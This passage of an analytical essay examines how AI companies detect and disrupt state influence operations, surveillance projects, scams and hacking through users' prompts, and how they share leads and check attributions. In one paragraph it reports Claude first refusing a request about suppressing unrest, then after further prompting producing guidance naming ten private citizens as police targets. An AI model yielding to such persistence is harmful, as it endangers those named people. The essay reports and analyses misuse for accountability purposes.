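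Nimmo can also point to other companies that investigate threat actors and publish their findings, such as Anthropic and Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that threat actors were increasingly using AI for reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in late 2025. This is a good answer to operators who switch between hosted models, but it doesn't help when no company hosts the model.

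Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, has collected prompt logs that applications such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on the machines where they run. Wehner also mentions that Gambit Security found Claude Code files after gaining access to an attacker's servers. These examples involve hosted models, but a similar lapse could expose a local one if an investigator reached the right machine.

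### What Anthropic still found in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gives little sign that using AI had stopped exposing operators to investigators by then. In some respects Anthropic saw more than OpenAI had in 2025, because several groups used Claude to carry out surveillance as well as to plan it.

A local Chinese state security bureau had Claude produce daily briefings on dissidents and civil society organisations abroad, then wrote up the method as a manual. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another China-based group compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders and Tibetan Buddhists, noting any potential leverage over them. In Iran, one unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out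 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

An operator who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria also used Claude to draft bids to sell surveillance platforms to Chinese government clients. OpenAI (2026) described a similar mix of uses in June, when it banned likely Chinese accounts that had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports and help design social media monitoring systems.

The operators in these cases included professional hackers. Anthropic linked one set of accounts to Russian espionage, consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian and other European targets, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in their plans and operations. Hackers with these resources could presumably have run their own model. Their use of a hosted one suggests that they considered the best commercial models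 worth the risk of exposure for difficult technical work.

The same report contains a clear example of the blind spot. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It covered roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and could generate an intelligence file on any phone number. The platform itself ran on local models. Anthropic could describe its design in detail and ban the subscriber, but acknowledged that the ban did not stop the deployed system.

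None of this measures how much activity has moved out of sight. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and said they were not typical misuse. More people also use AI now, so companies could catch more operators every year while seeing a smaller share of the total.

### What a ban costs

A ban ends the operator's access, but it also ends the company's view of what the operator does next. Banning A2Z seems to have been worth that loss. The operators had used AI for so many tasks that losing it disrupted most of their work, and the accounts OpenAI had identified were quiet during three sets of elections. The operators in Peer Review lost help with editing and debugging, but if their monitoring tool was already running on Llama, they could have kept using it. Banning them caused fairly little disruption and ended OpenAI's only known view of the tool.

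The alternative is to leave an account open and watch it. The plan against Takaichi shows what investigators can learn this way. ChatGPT refused the user in mid-October, but the user still had access at the end of the month and came back with the status report. It is unclear whether OpenAI had noticed the user by then.

A company that keeps watching an account also keeps providing it with the service. In the Syrian case, Claude was translating replies while the operator tried to recruit people, so each further day of observation could have put the operator in contact with more people. Refusals do not reliably solve this problem. Claude refused one Chinese user's request for a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. It is therefore hard to fault a company for banning quickly, even if its investigators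 learn less.

Investigators regain some of the visibility they lose through bans when operators return. Stop News returned to ChatGPT after its ban, and OpenAI recognised it and banned it again. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while running a fake-news operation. Nimmo thought A2Z's operators had also tried to return a couple of times before they gave up on ChatGPT. After that, OpenAI could follow their social media accounts but not their prompts.

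## Sharing leads and checking the findings

An AI company often depends on other investigators to find an operator's accounts. After it bans those accounts, it can no longer see the operator's prompts, so it also needs other investigators to follow what happens next. Three cases from 2024 and early 2025 illustrate what companies gained from sharing leads.

### How leads travelled

STORM-2035, the Iranian operation that ran websites posing as news outlets, involved three companies in turn:

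1. On 9 August 2024 Microsoft published a report on Iranian attempts to influence American voters, according to FDD (2024), a Washington research institute. Microsoft exposed a set of domains that it attributed to STORM-2035.
2. OpenAI investigated on the basis of that report and found ChatGPT accounts writing articles for five websites. The same users were generating short comments, which OpenAI traced to more than a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram that posed as a supporter of Scottish independence.
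3. OpenAI passed this information to other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian campaign it had already disrupted, which had targeted people in Scotland.

Nobody had previously connected the websites with the Scottish campaign in public. Microsoft knew the domains and Meta knew the Instagram account's history, but OpenAI could see the same people writing for both. OpenAI's report dates Meta's earlier disruption to 2021 in one passage and to December 2022 in another. Both link to Meta's December 2021 report, so 2021 is very likely correct.

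After Microsoft exposed the operation, one of the operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. X suspended accounts that had posted the comments. Social networks and AI companies can ban users but can't take down websites that someone else hosts, and in October 2024 Microsoft found the operation's websites still publishing about eight articles a week each.

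The second case began at OpenAI, which banned a group of accounts used to write and translate messages for a romance scam. The scammers posed as young women and replied to public posts, often about golf, by men who mostly appeared to be over 40, often doctors or other medical workers. They moved the conversation to a private messaging app, became affectionate, and then urged the man to put money into a trading app.

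After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta's investigators found activity that appeared to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia, aimed at Japanese and Chinese speakers, according to Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024). In these compounds, criminal groups force workers to defraud people online. OpenAI had seen what the scammers wrote with its tools, and Meta could look for the accounts they used on its own platforms. The compound was one part of a much larger problem, as Meta had removed more than two million accounts linked to scam centres that year.

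Meta also gave OpenAI a tip, which led it to accounts translating between Urdu and English for a "task scam". The scammers offered people well-paid remote work writing five-star reviews for luxury brands, then demanded an "activation fee" before they could withdraw their earnings. This scam also appeared to come from Cambodia, but OpenAI did not connect it to the compound Meta had found. The two companies seem to have exchanged separate leads, which is useful but less impressive than working back and forth on one investigation.

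Neither exchange of information established how much the victims lost. Some of the romance scammers' conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are more likely to know. Meta belongs to an anti-scam coalition that includes the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but didn't report any findings about payments in this case.

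In the third case, a tip from another company led OpenAI to the accounts of hackers potentially associated with North Korea. While debugging code to make a program start automatically on Apple computers, the hackers revealed web addresses where their malware could be downloaded. Security vendors did not appear to know about the files at those addresses. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service that shares suspicious material with the security industry. Several vendors now reliably detect the files.

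This is the most convincing of the three cases. A vendor can examine a malicious file without trusting OpenAI's view of who wrote it, and can protect its customers even if the link to North Korea is wrong. But OpenAI's report doesn't list the addresses, so a reader can't look up the malware and confirm the account.

### How often the lead starts elsewhere

Somebody outside OpenAI often noticed an operation first, as in two of these three cases. At least four of the 11 case studies in OpenAI's October 2024 report began with outside information. Besides STORM-2035 and SweetSpecter, they include CyberAv3ngers, a suspected Iranian group known for attacks on water systems, and a network in Rwanda that researchers at Clemson University had described publicly. The Rwandan operators had used ChatGPT to write election tweets, and some accounts posted hundreds of them an hour.

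The CyberAv3ngers case also shows why a company might share a tip with OpenAI. Earlier reporting had focused on the group's attacks on industrial controllers. The group's prompts mentioned other products it might try to exploit next, including routers and file-transfer software. OpenAI published a list of these requests, which gave the products' makers and users some warning.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often leads from AI companies reach a social network. Meta found some use of generative AI in every covert influence network it described, but in a list of nine case studies, it credited an AI company's information with the discovery of only one. The number may be higher, since Meta did not explain how it found several of the others. Some operators may also have used models that no company monitors. Even so, the report suggests that the visibility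 Nimmo describes does not yet give the platforms where operations publish a steady supply of leads.

Sharing leads does not always produce a public result. In late 2024 OpenAI told other companies about Empowering Ghana, a supposed youth organisation that supported one candidate in Ghana's presidential election. Its Instagram account had around 900,000 followers, and Instagram's transparency settings indicated that 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation. OpenAI thought the followers were probably fake but could not be certain from outside the platform. Meta, which owns Instagram, could presumably have confirmed whether they were, but OpenAI's account of the case includes no answer from Meta.

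### The International Burke Institute

Companies can test a lead against their own records, which most readers of a threat report cannot do. The International Burke Institute, the one network for which Meta credited OpenAI, was unusually easy for outsiders to examine because much of the operation was on a public website.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One of the copied articles, on migration governance, came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the site credited it to Kate Howell and used a photograph of an Australian food scientist of that name. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

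Journalists then checked the list of experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that two of them, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, whose article the site offered for download, told him she had no association with the site. He also searched the Wayback Machine, which archives old versions of websites, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. OpenAI's sample included articles dated September, so the site's operators may have backdated some of them, or the archive may have missed them.

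Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, works at the Council on Foreign Relations and could check the institute's list of experts with her colleagues. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, her report, says the institute listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute's website also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

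Press coverage can also introduce errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI had found 34 articles misattributed to other authors, but OpenAI had found 34 copied articles, and only some of them named the wrong author.

These checks leave little doubt that the institute misrepresented its experts and research, but they provide much less evidence about who ran it. The best public clue to a Russian connection is the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" in an article about Germany. "Svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called their former government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. The phrase suggests machine translation from a Slavic original, but not necessarily a Russian one. The stronger evidence came from ChatGPT, where users prompted in Russian, hid their location and asked the model to remove signs that they were Russian.

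Meta's investigation provides some support. Starting from OpenAI's information, Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts, and found its own links to people in Russia. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising, some of it in Guatemalan quetzales, to reach a few hundred followers. They had also created fake analysts and journalists with AI-generated photographs and videos. Two companies with different records attributed the operation to Russia, which makes a mistake less likely. But Meta already knew what OpenAI suspected, and it did not publish the evidence behind its attribution. It did publish technical indicators that other researchers could use to look for related activity.

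The institute rejected the allegations in a statement responding to a report by the French newspaper Le Monde. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute said it operates in Israel and maintains an open-access library "with full source attribution". That would explain why the site republished other people's papers, but not why it put a food scientist's name on one. After OpenAI's report appeared, the site changed the byline on that paper to Kate Hooper, one of its real authors.

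The institute's better argument was that third parties' use of its publications and index was not evidence of cooperation or shared purpose. OpenAI had found signs that a handful of real people in Israel represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the Russian operators. They may not have known about the operators.

However, the ChatGPT users not only cited the institute but also generated text that appeared on accounts with its name and logo, including its Substack account. An unconnected admirer would not normally be able to post from those accounts. Outsiders can see the Substack posts, but they have to rely on OpenAI's claim that somebody in Russia generated them. Brandt pointed out that the institute's statement was unsigned and that its website names no founder or leader, so there is no obvious person to ask.

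### Data Center Bandwagon

Outsiders had much less evidence to check in the Data Center Bandwagon case, and OpenAI had a direct interest in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted them on X beside links to real news stories. Some of the comic strips drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about the prices a power grid operator pays to secure enough capacity. The posts could therefore have been partly or even largely accurate, although the people posting them lied about who they were.

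OpenAI judged that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had given ChatGPT their work reports and a document on how to influence public opinion and avoid detection by social networks. OpenAI summarised this material but did not reproduce it or name the company. By contrast, it had named DigitSol, a business with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, as the company linked to Empowering Ghana. Naming a company lets journalists look into it and gives the company a chance to respond. In Data Center Bandwagon, outsiders could find the posts on X and judge whether the accounts looked fake, but they could not test the connection to a contractor or its government clients. This matters more because internal documents can exaggerate.

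OpenAI needs data centres, which it described in the report as "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI could benefit if the public came to associate opposition to data centres with China. That is a good reason to want more evidence than usual, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI invented or distorted the case.

The other campaign in the report, Tech and Tariffs, involved OpenAI even more directly. A network of fake accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that this had harmed their lives. OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false", but it was both their target and the investigator, and outsiders have little means of checking its denial. The evidence for coordination was easier for outsiders to check because it came from behaviour on X. Accounts from the two groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other, and accounts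 making the false claims repeatedly promoted posts from the Tech and Tariffs group. X had made its own decision, independently of OpenAI's assessment, to suspend the accounts that quoted the tweet, but the suspensions also make their behaviour harder for others to examine now.

Some press coverage of the report was sceptical. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* added in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI had similarly seen no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity in Data Center Bandwagon, and it rated Tech and Tariffs Category 1 on the Breakout Scale. It argued that the cases mattered because they revealed which messages Chinese operators were testing.

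OpenAI also anticipated the charge that it was portraying its critics as foreign agents. It called the debate legitimate and wrote that the operators had tried to exploit "existing public concerns about energy prices". It didn't claim that China had created the opposition or that ordinary opponents were insincere. This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the report, but a politician or lobbyist could still cite the headline against a local campaign. OpenAI has also published reports on similarly small operations on subjects in which it has no obvious commercial stake, such as the Rwandan election, which helps its case.

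More openness would settle some of these doubts. The researchers Josh A. Goldstein and Renée DiResta argued that independent researchers should have access to data so they can confirm or refute a company's claims. Twitter once released large sets of posts from state-linked accounts for this purpose. Their op-ed, a response to OpenAI's first report on influence operations, is listed in CSET's *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024). Brandt wants AI companies to report on threats as routinely as social media companies do, partly to give journalists and academics leads. Regular reports would help them find more cases, but they would still rely on the company's description of the prompts.

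### Reading users' conversations

Prompts are harder to release than tweets because the people who wrote them expected privacy. The same concern applies to Nimmo's whole argument, since the visibility he values comes from examining what users type. Few people will sympathise with a scammer whose messages an investigator reads, but investigators can't always tell in advance who is a scammer, so they may also read innocent people's messages.

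OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that innocent users also make, such as translating text, modifying code and creating a website. It said it wanted to stop threats without disrupting everyday users. But some of the accounts investigators examine for context will belong to innocent people.

Investigating an account can expose a lot of unrelated material, even when the suspicion is correct. Some of the Iranian accounts that OpenAI banned in early 2025 were used only occasionally to write propaganda, and more often to get help designing materials for teaching English and Spanish. OpenAI mentioned this because earlier reporting had attributed Iranian activity to people with a background in teaching English. The detail may help with attribution, but it also describes somebody's ordinary work.

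Threat actors' chats can also contain other people's words. The Cambodian romance scammers used ChatGPT to translate their targets' replies into Chinese. The targeted men had not chosen to share anything with OpenAI, but its investigators could read how they responded to the flirting and whether they became suspicious. Most of them would probably welcome the investigation but be less happy to see the conversations in a data set for researchers.

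AI also makes this kind of reading faster. In the SweetSpecter case, OpenAI used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the hackers' conversations, and said its tools had cut some steps of an investigation from days to minutes. A team that once had to choose a few accounts to read closely can now examine many more. This makes threat actors easier to catch, and it also removes a practical limit on how much of other users' activity a company can inspect.

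OpenAI's usage policies forbid fraud and the unauthorised monitoring of individuals, which gives its investigators grounds to act against scammers and the makers of surveillance tools. These policies restrict users, but the privacy objection is about restrictions on the company. Nimmo has described some internal safeguards: his team considers competing hypotheses, needs approval within the company and drops some cases. Considering other explanations should reduce false accusations, and dropping some cases suggests that investigators do not treat every suspicion as proof. But the published reports cover cases that passed these tests, so they don't show how often the team suspected the wrong person.

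Sharing raises a further concern because information leaves the company that collected it. OpenAI has passed findings to authorities and other companies, and Anthropic says it does the same "where appropriate". The cases suggest that a lead can often be useful even if it contains little information. The security vendors needed only a web address with the identifying details removed, and Meta could identify the Scottish account without reading anyone's ChatGPT history. The evidence for attribution, however, may be spread across months of conversations. For cases like Data Center Bandwagon, one compromise would be to let an independent reviewer confidentially read the relevant prompts and a sample of the cases that OpenAI dropped.
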